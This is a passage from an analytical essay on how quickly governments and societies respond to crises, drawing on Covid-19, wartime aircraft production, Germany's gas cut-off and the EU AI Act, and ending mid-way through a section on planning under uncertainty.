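The UK's four governments did not act early. Hallett's *Module 2 Report* calls February 2020 "a lost month". Scientists knew that the virus was causing far more serious illness in China than officials there had reported, and that it had spread abroad, but none of the governments moved faster. By 13 March, it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. The UK government advised people to avoid contact with others on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March.

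Hallett found that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, a reduction of 48 percent. She also thinks a compulsory lockdown might conceivably have been unnecessary if ministers had introduced the milder restrictions of 16 March sooner.

The estimate comes from a model. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* has almost the same figures. It estimates that a lockdown a week earlier would have cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600. The 95 percent range for the lower figure is 15,900 to 38,400, so the earlier lockdown might have saved as few as about 10,000 lives or as many as about 33,000. A lockdown a week later than the actual one would have raised deaths to 132,800.

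*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* uses a different model and estimates a larger saving of 34,000 lives by 1 June, with a lockdown of 35 days instead of 69. One reason the estimate is larger is that this model brings forward voluntary distancing as well as the lockdown. Its 74 percent cut in cases is close to what simple arithmetic would suggest. If cases double every three and a half days, they double twice in a week, so acting a week earlier leaves about a quarter as many.

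*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled history. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3 percent on average.

The critics are right that 23,000 is too precise, and that nobody can check how people would have behaved if events that March had gone differently. Many people were already staying at home before the law required it. But the 3 percent figure is an average over many places and policies, while the inquiry asked about one country at a time when infections were multiplying several times over each week or two. When infections grow that fast, timing matters much more than the average strictness of the rules.

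The modellers raised a more serious qualification. An earlier lockdown would have left more people without immunity, so the second wave could have been larger unless ministers had also acted earlier in the autumn. They did not, so the number of lives saved over the whole pandemic could have been well below 23,000. But people who avoided infection in the spring had a better chance of staying well until a vaccine arrived.

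The second wave is also evidence against blaming the failures of 2020 mainly on a lack of precedent. By September, ministers had better data, more tests, repeated warnings and their own experience from the spring. They still acted late in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Hallett calls the repeated failures "inexcusable". She thinks a short lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented England's November lockdown. Scotland introduced strict local measures quickly and did not need a nationwide lockdown that autumn. The governments did better with the Delta variant in 2021, when they postponed lifting restrictions so that more people could be vaccinated first. It had taken them more than a year and three lockdowns in England to learn this, even though they could see the results of a mistake within weeks.

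### Whether preparedness scores predicted the outcome

Comparing many countries might show whether preparation helped in general. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index. It rated 195 countries on a scale of 0 to 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and for related conditions such as health systems and political stability. The United States came first with 83.5, the United Kingdom second with 77.9 and New Zealand 35th with 54.0.

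Early comparisons cast doubt on the index because countries with higher scores tended to report more Covid deaths. Differences in age and in how well countries count deaths account for much of this. Well-prepared countries tend to be rich, so they have more old people, who were far more likely to die if infected. They also count deaths better than poorer countries do. In India, for example, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 4.7 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about ten times the official Covid toll.

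The largest early attempt to deal with these problems was *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, which the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators published in *The Lancet* in 2022. They studied 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021, using estimates of all infections instead of reported cases. They looked separately at how many people caught the virus, adjusting for season, and at what share of infected people died, adjusting for age. Population age accounted for about 47 percent of the variation between countries in the share who died. Preparedness scores had no meaningful association with either measure.

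Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections, and the richer ones among them also vaccinated more people. If the link between trust and infections is causal, raising trust in other people everywhere to Denmark's level would have prevented about 40 percent of the world's infections, and raising trust in government to Denmark's level would have prevented about 13 percent.

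In 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues came to a different conclusion in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. They used excess deaths, which include deaths that officials never recorded as Covid, and compared each country's total with the number expected from its age structure:

comparative mortality ratio = *D* / Σ(*n*<sub>*a*</sub> × *m*<sub>*a*</sub>)

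Here *D* is the country's excess deaths, *n*<sub>*a*</sub> is the number of people in age group *a*, and *m*<sub>*a*</sub> is the Covid death rate for that age group in a reference country. Suppose the reference rates are 5 deaths per 1,000 people over 65 and 0.2 per 1,000 younger people. At those rates, a country of a million people would have 1,160 deaths if 200,000 of them were over 65, and 392 if only 40,000 were. If two such countries each had 800 excess deaths, the ratio would be 0.69 in the older country and 2.04 in the younger one, so the older country would have done about three times better for its age structure.

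After also adjusting for income, Ledesma and colleagues found that higher preparedness scores were associated with lower ratios (regression coefficient −0.21, 95 percent range −0.35 to −0.08). The association was strongest for the "risk environment" part of the index, which covers factors such as political stability and infrastructure rather than laboratories or stockpiles.

The early comparisons were misleading partly because they did not adjust for age and unreported deaths. That cannot fully explain why these two studies reached different results, since the Lancet study also adjusted for both. One likely reason is that they measured different outcomes. Preparation might slightly reduce both infections and the chance that an infected person dies, and a study that examines the two separately could miss a benefit that shows up in total deaths.

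The result also depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. Many countries do not register most deaths, so researchers use models to fill the gaps. Ledesma and colleagues found the benefit with estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle, but not with those from WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported Covid deaths. A model that predicts missing deaths partly from a country's wealth or health care could also create some of the association by itself. Independent replication is more valuable because several of the researchers had helped to produce the index, though that is no reason to dismiss the result.

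The evidence therefore suggests that preparedness helped modestly at most, and it does not support the ranking at the top of the list. The index mainly measured what a country had, not whether its leaders would use it. Hallett observes that anyone reassured by Britain's ranking should have asked "prepared for what?" Similarly, the United States had excellent laboratories, but many Americans could not afford to see a doctor or did not believe officials.

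The evidence on trust is not much firmer, because countries with high trust also tend to have less corruption and better public services. The PRIME Commission, convened by the National University of Singapore and *The Lancet*, looked at 20 countries in more detail. Cullinan reports that places with universal health coverage, social protection and trusted institutions, such as New Zealand, South Korea, Finland and Bhutan, did better. Elsewhere, many people could not follow the rules even if they trusted the government. In Ethiopia, Indonesia, Mozambique, Tanzania and Lebanon, lockdowns left some households hungry within days. Indonesians without a national identity number could not get vaccinated, and Peru's emergency payments did not cover domestic workers.

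Case studies like these cannot show how much each factor contributed, but they suggest a practical reason why governments need both trust and general capacity. A government that asks people to stay at home needs them to believe that staying home is necessary, and it needs some way to pay them while they are there.

### Why the vaccines came so quickly

Vaccines were the most successful part of the response. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, took about four years to develop in the 1960s. The first Covid-19 vaccine to complete a large trial did so less than eleven months after the virus's genome was published, but it relied on much older research.

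| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman show how to alter messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions to cells, so that it causes much less inflammation |
| 2017 | Researchers working on MERS publish a way to hold the coronavirus spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system |
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the genome of the new virus |
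| 13 January | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settle the design of their vaccine |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives it |
| May to August | The British and American governments order hundreds of millions of doses of unproven vaccines |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech each begin a large trial |
| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech announce their first results |
| 2 December | The United Kingdom authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine |

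The design took two days because researchers had already done most of the work on other coronaviruses. They didn't know which virus would come next, so their work counts as general capacity, though it was aimed at one family of viruses. Networks that the United States had built for HIV research also helped recruit volunteers. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which governments and charities had founded in 2017, began paying for Covid-19 vaccine work in January 2020.

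Governments improvised most of the financing. Companies normally wait for trial results before they build factories, because most experimental vaccines fail. In July 2020, the US government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine if regulators authorised it. It also paid other companies in advance to make doses while the trials were still running, which saved months. Governments ordered several kinds of vaccine because they could not tell which would work, and some did fail. Merck, one of the most experienced vaccine makers, abandoned both of its candidates in January 2021.

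Luck helped too. The spike protein proved to be a good vaccine target, while about four decades of research have not produced an HIV vaccine. If the pandemic virus had come from a little-studied family, the same money might have bought far less in 2020.

General capacity cost little compared with the damage from the pandemic. Britain had a scheme for "hibernated" research, in which scientists design a study in advance and start it as soon as an outbreak begins. Hallett found that the government committed only about £3.8 million to nine such contracts from 2009 to January 2020. She puts the government's total spending on the pandemic at more than £376 billion.

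The early orders also contributed to a very unequal distribution. Rich countries bought much of the first year's supply before anyone knew which vaccines would work. COVAX, an international scheme for sharing doses, planned to deliver about two billion by the end of 2021 but did not deliver its billionth until January 2022. At the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

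Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022) that vaccines prevented 14.4 million Covid deaths in their first year of use. They also estimated that vaccines would have prevented 45 percent more deaths in low-income countries if every country had reached COVAX's target of vaccinating 20 percent of its people. No institution with the money and authority to share doses existed before the pandemic, and setting one up during it proved harder than arranging to buy vaccines.

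### What governments changed and what lapsed

British officials concluded that they should rely less on plans. Christopher Wormald, then the most senior civil servant in the health department, told the inquiry that they had been "overreliant on plans, period" and now thought more about flexible capabilities. Hallett agrees that Britain needs such capabilities but also wants ministers to work through a wide range of scenarios in advance, including when a lockdown would be justified. Her addition seems important because, although mass testing would have helped in February 2020, ministers also needed to have thought about what to do once tests showed that the virus was spreading.

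The UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) replaced the 2011 document on 25 March 2026. It is backed by about £1 billion of investment in health protection, according to HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*. National Health Executive reports that the measures include better services for mass testing and contact tracing, and larger stockpiles of the chemicals that laboratories need early in an outbreak. The government intends to improve these capabilities by 2030 and stresses that the strategy is not a plan for responding to a pandemic. Before the autumn of 2025, Marsh told the board of NHS England in *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* that officials were still developing a response plan.

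Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, took place on three days in September and October 2025. Thousands of people responded to an imaginary new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a minister's statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Choosing an enterovirus was sensible because participants had to think about something other than influenza or another coronavirus. In January 2026, the government told the House of Lords that it would hold a further phase on recovery that summer and report on the whole exercise in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

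Continuing to hold exercises will matter more than any single one. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends a UK-wide exercise at least every three years, with published findings (*Inquiry Recommendations*). An influenza exercise in 2016 exposed serious weaknesses in the old plans, but officials had not finished most of the resulting work when Covid-19 arrived.

Other capacity has already been lost. Scientists abroad admired Britain's infection survey, which tested a random sample of households, but it stopped in March 2023. The British government sold a new vaccine manufacturing centre in 2022, before it opened. In August 2025, the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although the fastest vaccines of the pandemic had used mRNA. The United States left WHO in January 2026.

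International reform has been slow. According to WHO, its member states adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and treatments that result. The agreement would have manufacturers that join the system set aside 20 percent of their pandemic production for WHO to distribute, at least half of it as donations, which would directly address the failure of 2021. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that by October negotiators had not agreed on what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, or on the rules for laboratories and databases. After another round in November, countries recommitted to finishing the annex in time for WHO's annual assembly in May 2027, more than seven years after the pandemic began (WHO, *Member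 States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

Under the 100 Days Mission, some governments and researchers also aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Report Release* (2026) describes a study, with CEPI and RAND Europe, of how armed forces and health agencies could work together to meet this target. For Covid-19, 100 days from the publication of the genome would have been 20 April 2020, three months before the large vaccine trials started. Researchers could probably meet such a target only if they had already tested a similar vaccine against a related virus, so it depends heavily on work done before anyone knows what the threat is.

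### How severe a test it was

Covid-19 was a mild test of pandemic plans in terms of its death rate. Before vaccines, it killed less than 1 percent of the people it infected worldwide, while SARS killed about a tenth of its known patients. A virus that spread like Covid-19 and was as deadly as SARS would have killed far more people. Even 28 million excess deaths from Covid-19 amount to about one person in 280, while the Black Death killed a third or more of the people in the places it struck.

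Most infrastructure also kept working. Enough staff went to work at power stations, water companies, farms and internet providers, partly because most working-age people faced a fairly low risk. Other people delivered food and kept the networks running, which allowed many office workers to stay at home, scientists to design vaccines and companies to ship them. Nobody knows how many essential workers would have turned up if one in ten infected people had been dying, so the success of general capacity in 2020 is weaker evidence that it would help in a disruption that removed the people and machines it consists of.

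The available remedy was also unusually simple. People could slow the virus by keeping away from each other, which needed no new technology and worked before anyone understood the disease well. A government facing a different kind of disruption might have no equivalent way to gain time.

Even so, the response sometimes came close to failing. Advisers had repeatedly warned that the greatest strategic risk was a variant able to escape immunity, but Hallett found that the four UK governments had no detailed plans for one. The Omicron variant arrived in late 2021 and spread much faster than earlier variants. It was less severe, and vaccines still gave some protection, but from November 2021 to June 2022 the UK still recorded over 30,000 deaths of people with Covid-19. Hallett concludes that if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants, "the consequences would have been disastrous".

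## How fast societies can respond once they decide to act

If Omicron had been deadlier, Britain's governments would have had to devise a response while infections multiplied. The harm from such a delay depends on both how long the response takes and how fast the danger grows.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose that something doubles in size every *D* days. After one doubling time it is twice its original size, after two it is four times, and after *n* it is 2<sup>*n*</sup> times. A response delay of *L* days contains *L*/*D* doubling times, so by the time a countermeasure takes effect, the danger has grown by a factor of

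2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup>

If an outbreak doubles every 3.5 days and the response takes two weeks, infections double four times, and 100 cases become 1,600. The same calculation applies over years. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double ten times during a three-year legislative process, becoming about 1,000 times as long.

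Time horizons measure what AI can do rather than how much harm it causes. Over those three years, AI would go from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take about six months of full-time work, but it would not become a thousand times as dangerous. Harm depends on who uses the systems, what they use them for and how good the defences are. It might stay close to zero for years and then jump when AI became able to do one particular dangerous thing. Growth in time horizons may also stop. AI progress could slow if developers ran short of computing power, just as an outbreak slows when fewer people are left to infect.

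While a problem keeps doubling, responding one doubling time sooner halves its final size, however long the rest of the delay is. Slowing the growth can help just as much. If people keep apart and an outbreak doubles every seven days instead of every 3.5, a two-week delay means four times as many infections instead of sixteen. Spare capacity adds less time than one might expect. At the faster rate, a hospital with room for eight times its present number of patients would fill up in three doublings, or ten and a half days, and doubling its beds would add only three and a half days.

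The formula also shows when societies don't need to hurry. During a four-week public consultation, the outbreak would grow 256-fold, while AI time horizons would grow by about 19 percent and a danger that doubled every two years would grow by about 3 percent. Even for AI, a month of consultation matters much less than years of negotiation.

### Where the time goes

A response delay has five main parts, and governments can shorten each of them to some extent before an emergency.

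| Part | Why it takes time | How to shorten it in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The signs are ambiguous, or the people who have the data do not share them | Regular measurement and duties to report |
| Agreement | Leaders disagree about the danger, the remedy and who should pay | Rehearsals, and early decisions about what would trigger action |
| Legal authority | Legislatures have to pass laws, and officials have to give notice and sign contracts | Standby powers, draft laws and draft contracts |
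| Production | Firms have to build factories, train staff and find materials | Stocks, spare capacity and trial orders |
| Public compliance | People have to learn about a measure, believe in it and be able to afford it | Honest information, and a ready way to pay people who lose income |

Suppose that in the outbreak above, detection takes three days, agreement four, legal authority two, production three and compliance two. If ministers already have the powers they need, the delay falls from 14 days to 12, and infections grow about elevenfold instead of sixteenfold. Saving two days at any other stage would have the same effect, so a government should start with whichever stage is easiest to shorten. It can also run stages at the same time, as vaccine makers did in 2020 when they manufactured doses before their trials finished.

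Legal authorization and production are probably the easiest steps to speed up, because officials can draft a law or keep a factory in reserve without knowing exactly what they will need it for. Agreement is harder to speed up, since people who accept a plan in principle may change their minds when they learn what it requires of them. Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments should prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence appears. That would save much of the drafting time, but somebody would still have to decide whether the evidence was strong enough.

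### American aircraft in the Second World War

The growth of American aircraft production during the Second World War is a well-known example of a fast industrial response. The US military accepted 255 aircraft from factories in January 1940 and 9,086 in March 1944, the peak month, according to the wartime statistics in *Aircraft and Equipment*.

Much of this growth came before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The military accepted 2,128 aircraft in November 1941, more than eight times as many as in January 1940, so monthly output had doubled about every seven months. From then until the peak, it doubled about every 13 months.

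The official air force history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, gives Britain and France much of the credit for the growth of American aircraft production. They began ordering American planes in 1938 to catch up with Germany, and by September 1940, British orders and planned orders came to more than 14,000 aircraft. The history estimates that the factories the two countries paid for brought forward the peak of American production by as much as a year. The industry's floor space grew from 9.5 million square feet at the start of 1939 to 25.5 million two years later.

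America's own plans were less useful. Military officials had surveyed about 20,000 industrial plants and earmarked roughly half of them for war production. But the law required the Air Corps to put its contracts out to competitive bidding, so it could not place orders directly with the firms it had chosen. By the time Congress allowed negotiated contracts in July 1940, the plans were mostly out of date and far too small.

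President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes on 16 May 1940, but that summer a dispute over profits and taxes almost stopped the buying. In June, Congress cut the maximum profit on aircraft contracts from 12 percent of cost to 8, and manufacturers refused to sign. They also feared that new factories would sit empty once the emergency ended, so they wanted to write off the cost of building them against tax over five years instead of sixteen to twenty. Seven weeks after Congress had provided $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33. In October, Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and allowed the faster write-off. The government eventually paid almost 90 percent of the cost of expanding and converting factories.

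Monthly aircraft deliveries first reached a rate of 50,000 a year in August 1942, 27 months after Roosevelt's speech, and more than a third of that month's planes were trainers. Even Ford, with its long experience of mass production, needed time to learn to build bombers. It received a trial order in 1941, and its Willow Run plant in Michigan delivered 24 bombers in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944.

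Twenty-seven months was very fast for heavy industry, but something that doubled every 3.6 months would grow about 180-fold in that time. Counting from Pearl Harbor also makes the country's response look much faster than it was, because foreign customers had started paying for the expansion more than three years earlier.

### Germany without Russian gas

Germany adapted within months to the loss of Russian gas. In 2021, it imported about 55 percent of its gas from Russia and had no terminal of its own for receiving liquefied natural gas by ship. On 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues published *What If?*, a paper they had written in ten days. It forecast that if the supply stopped, Germany's output in the first year would be 1 to 3 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible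 to rely on such mathematical models, and studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 percent.

The disagreement was mainly about how easily firms could manage with less gas. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, explain it with a simple model. Let *g* be the fraction of the normal gas supply that remains, α the share of gas in the economy, and σ the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other things can replace gas. If nothing else changes, output as a fraction of its normal level is

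*Y* = [α*g*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + 1 − α]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

If nothing can replace gas (σ = 0), a 20 percent cut in gas reduces output by 20 percent. If σ is 0.05 and gas makes up 1 percent of the economy, the same cut reduces output by 2.7 percent. A little flexibility makes a large difference because gas is a small part of the economy. If its share were 2 percent, the loss would be 4.5 percent. Flexibility also increases with time, since a glassmaker cannot switch a furnace from gas to oil overnight but may manage it in a few months.

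Germany decided against an embargo, but Russia sharply reduced deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 percent of its previous consumption. Extra imports from elsewhere equalled 33 percent of previous consumption, and users cut their consumption by 20 percent, which left some gas for storage. Norway supplied almost half of the extra imports. Most of the LNG came through terminals in neighbouring countries, because Germany did not open its own first terminal until 17 December.

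Germany's economy grew by nearly 2 percent in 2022 as a whole, but it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated. Production fell by almost 20 percent in energy-intensive industries but only slightly in others. The chief executive of the chemical company BASF had warned that a cut-off of Russian gas could destroy the entire economy. The company made less ammonia in Germany and imported it, including from its own American plant.

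These figures all but rule out the highest forecasts. If the cut-off had reduced Germany's output by 12 percent, the economy would otherwise have grown by about 12 percent, which is implausible. The figures cannot confirm a loss of 1 to 3 percent, because nobody knows how much Germany would have grown with Russian gas. Output also leaves out the damage from much higher prices for imported gas. Germans' spending on gas rose from about 1 percent of national expenditure to about 4 percent at its peak.

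Moll and Schularick helped write the forecast they assessed, but they acknowledge some of its mistakes. The model left out how families who pay more for energy buy less of everything else, which reduces other people's incomes. In a second paper, written before the full cut-off, the forecasters expected power stations to use 45 percent less gas, but their use fell by 2 percent. Many French nuclear reactors were out of service that year, and drought had reduced hydroelectric power. Moll and colleagues conclude that Germany had more bad luck than good. They estimate that mild weather accounted for only about 13 percent of the gas saved in 2022.

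They also argue that Germany could have coped if Russian gas had been cut off at the end of March. Germany imported enough Russian gas between April and August to fill about 40 percent of its storage, and it ended the winter with storage about 65 percent full. Without those imports, and with everything else unchanged, storage would have been about 25 percent full. The earlier cut-off could still have cost more, because prices would have risen sooner.

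Government policy made a difference too. Economic models of this kind assume that high prices give people a reason to use less, as Hassan (2023) points out in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*. Germany helped people with their bills without removing that reason. If the price of gas rose from 5 cents to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill for a household that normally used 10,000 kilowatt-hours would rise from €500 to €2,500. The government paid the household the difference between 25 cents and 12 cents on 80 percent of its past use, or €1,040, however much gas it now used. The household therefore still saved 25 cents for each kilowatt-hour it did without, whereas a price cap of 12 cents would have reduced that saving to 12 cents.

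### The EU's AI Act

Ordinary legislation usually takes much longer. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bases its rules on how risky a use of AI is. The table combines dates from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
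|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law | 0 |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council, which represents national governments, agrees its position | 20 |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament votes on its amendments | 26 |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators for the Council and Parliament reach a deal | 32 |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council gives final approval | 37 |
| 1 August 2024 | The law enters into force | 39 |
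| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models apply | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement begins for the rules already in effect | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into products apply | 87 |

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules, which cover uses such as sorting job applications and marking exams, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them (Euronews, 2025), and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, about five weeks before the original deadline. The legislators wanted technical standards and other support to be ready first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Even after the law had passed, companies still needed to know in detail how to comply with it.

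AI changed while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. The Commission's original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is built on such a model, in November 2022, a week before the Council agreed its position. Negotiators agreed on rules for these models about a year later, so the long process at least gave them time to correct the omission.

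Some of the 87 months were deliberate, because the EU did not write the Act as an emergency measure and wanted to give companies time to prepare. The EU can move much faster. On 20 July 2022, the Commission proposed that member states cut their gas use by 15 percent, and the Council adopted the regulation 16 days later, on 5 August. It used a treaty power that lets national governments act in some emergencies without a vote in the European Parliament. The cut was voluntary unless the Council declared an alert, which made agreement easier. It also helped that the legal authority already existed and that everyone knew winter was coming.

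### What the fast responses had in common

The American aircraft programme and Germany's response to the gas cut-off both began with a signal that was hard to ignore. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 made the danger obvious to Congress. In 2022, high gas prices led millions of people and firms to use less gas, and each could decide how to do so without waiting for a national plan.

Even a strong signal can take time to understand. Russia began withholding gas in 2021, when the state company Gazprom kept the German storage it controlled almost empty. The European gas price rose from under €20 per megawatt-hour to nearly €150 by December. Moll and colleagues write that few people noticed the cause, partly because data on gas flows were hard to obtain and some commentators offered technical or commercial explanations.

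An unfamiliar disruption might produce no useful price signal. Gas became expensive because it was scarce, but the price of an AI system doesn't rise because it might help someone make a weapon. If AI becomes cheaper and more useful, prices will encourage people to use more of it, even if that endangers others.

The responses also relied on things that already existed. The United States had skilled engineers, a large car industry and foreign customers willing to pay for new factories. Germany had pipelines to its neighbours, and Norway had gas to sell. Other European countries helped by using less gas, including countries that had never depended heavily on Russia, and the EU as a whole cut its consumption by 18 percent that winter. In a disruption that hit every region at once, a country's neighbours might have nothing to spare. A disruption to many essential goods would also cost more than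 the loss of gas, for the same reason that doubling α in the model increases the loss.

People also knew what they were trying to achieve. Officials could count aircraft or measure the gas in storage, and argue about methods without arguing about the aim. With an unfamiliar technology, people may disagree about whether to stop it, slow it down or spread it more widely, and factories and money are of little use until that is settled.

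Some new dangers would still meet most of these conditions. A deadly new virus, for example, would be frightening and visible, and researchers would know they needed a vaccine. The hardest case would be a gradual loss of human control over AI systems that most people found useful. It might have no obvious enemy, no rising price and no agreed measure of success.

### The costs of haste

Fast responses waste money because people have to order things before they know how much they will need. By the spring of 1944, American factories were making more aircraft than the military could use. This waste was probably worth accepting to avoid a shortage, but a country could not accept the same waste for every predicted danger.

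A fast response can also shift harm to other countries. In 2022, Europe obtained much of its extra LNG by outbidding other buyers. Poorer importers such as Pakistan and Bangladesh could not afford the new prices and had long power cuts. Europe's success is therefore weaker evidence of how the whole world would cope with a shortage.

Emergencies weaken the checks that catch mistakes. Less than eleven weeks after Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt signed the order that led the army to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes on the West Coast and confine them in camps. Most were American citizens. Congress did not formally apologise until 1988. Chan and colleagues see a similar danger in powers to slow AI research. If those powers are badly designed, a government could use them to hold back every company except one it favours.

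Standby powers are safer if legislators debate them before the emergency, set an end date and let courts review how officials use them. This keeps some of the benefits of slow lawmaking without delaying the response to the crisis. But legislators have to imagine the emergency well enough to decide which powers would help.

### How to measure the delay

Timed exercises could show how quickly governments respond to something unfamiliar. Organisers would send officials a series of ambiguous warnings, starting on an unannounced day, and record how long they took to recognise the danger, agree on a response and find the legal authority for it. Randomly chosen teams would have draft laws and agreed triggers for action, and the rest would not. The exercises would need to cover both familiar and unfamiliar dangers, including some with no visible enemy or rising price. Chan and colleagues recommend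 war games that simulate an intelligence explosion, which could serve this purpose if the organisers timed the responses.

Exercises would probably make agreement look too easy, because participants don't risk losing an election or a fortune. They also can't show how fast a factory can change what it makes, but small trial orders can. From 1927, the US War Department asked Congress to fund "educational orders", small contracts for military equipment that would give firms practice and show how quickly they could produce it. Congress didn't pass the necessary law until 1938. A government could run the same test today by ordering a small batch of ventilators or water filters from a company that had never made them.

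If officials handled unfamiliar dangers almost as quickly as familiar ones, Narayanan and Kapoor would have more reason to expect societies to adjust as problems appear. If officials took several times longer even with the laws and money ready, the main delay would be in recognising the danger and agreeing on what to do. Better measurement and earlier debate about goals would then help much more than additional standby powers.

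## How to prepare without knowing what is coming

Standby powers, trial orders and spare capacity cost money, and no government can afford every measure that might one day save time. Ranking dangers by likelihood and harm, as British officials do, works badly under deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities. Lempert (2025) warns in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that searching for predictions can then do more harm than good.

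Beard and Hobson (2024) write in *An Anthology of Global Risk* that people often ask researchers who study global catastrophes what they should worry about most. Beard and Hobson compare this question to the story of Noah, who survived because he knew a flood was coming. Officials can instead ask which measures would help in many different disasters. Wildavsky based his case for resilience on much the same idea, and analysts have since turned it into procedures that a government can follow.

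### Testing a plan against many futures

Most planners start from a best estimate of the future and look for a plan that suits it. Lempert and Popper, analysts at the RAND Corporation, began developing an alternative called robust decision making in the early 1990s, after working separately on problems such as climate change and Eastern Europe's move from communism to markets. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends this approach, which has four steps.

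1. The people who have to decide list their goals, the actions open to them and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to work out how each plan would perform under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for what the bad outcomes have in common.
4. The group changes the plan to deal with those conditions and tests it again.

Analysts often compare plans by their regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan would have done there. If *V*(*s*, *f*) is the value of plan *s* in future *f*, and *s*′ stands for any of the available plans, then

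regret = max<sub>*s*′</sub> *V*(*s*′, *f*) − *V*(*s*, *f*)

A robust plan has low regret in most futures, even if it is not the best plan in any of them.

RAND analysts tried the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. They tested the agency's 2005 plan in hundreds of futures and found that costs became very high when three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked through to the groundwater. The agency's managers could then discuss whether to guard against that combination, which is easier than agreeing on a climate forecast.

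A thousand scenarios can all leave out the same possibility. An analyst in 2019 who modeled an influenza pandemic at a thousand levels of severity would have learned nothing about lockdowns if nobody had listed them as an option.

### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

Adaptive pathways divide a plan into steps and leave the later ones open until people know more. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out the method and uses it to plan water management in the Rhine delta in the Netherlands.

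Planners first agree on what would count as failure, such as a flood defence that no longer holds back a storm of a certain size. They then work out how much change each measure can withstand. Suppose higher river walls can cope with one metre of sea level rise and a new barrier with two. Climate forecasts affect when the sea will reach those limits, but not the limits themselves. Planners then arrange the measures into sequences, or pathways, and choose first steps that keep several later steps possible.

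They also need a signal that tells them when to move to the next step. Floods are a poor signal because they are rare, so a defence could become inadequate years before one happened. A steady trend, such as the average sea level, gives earlier warning. The signal has to come early enough for people to act on it:

latest decision date = date when the present measure fails − time needed to plan and build the next one

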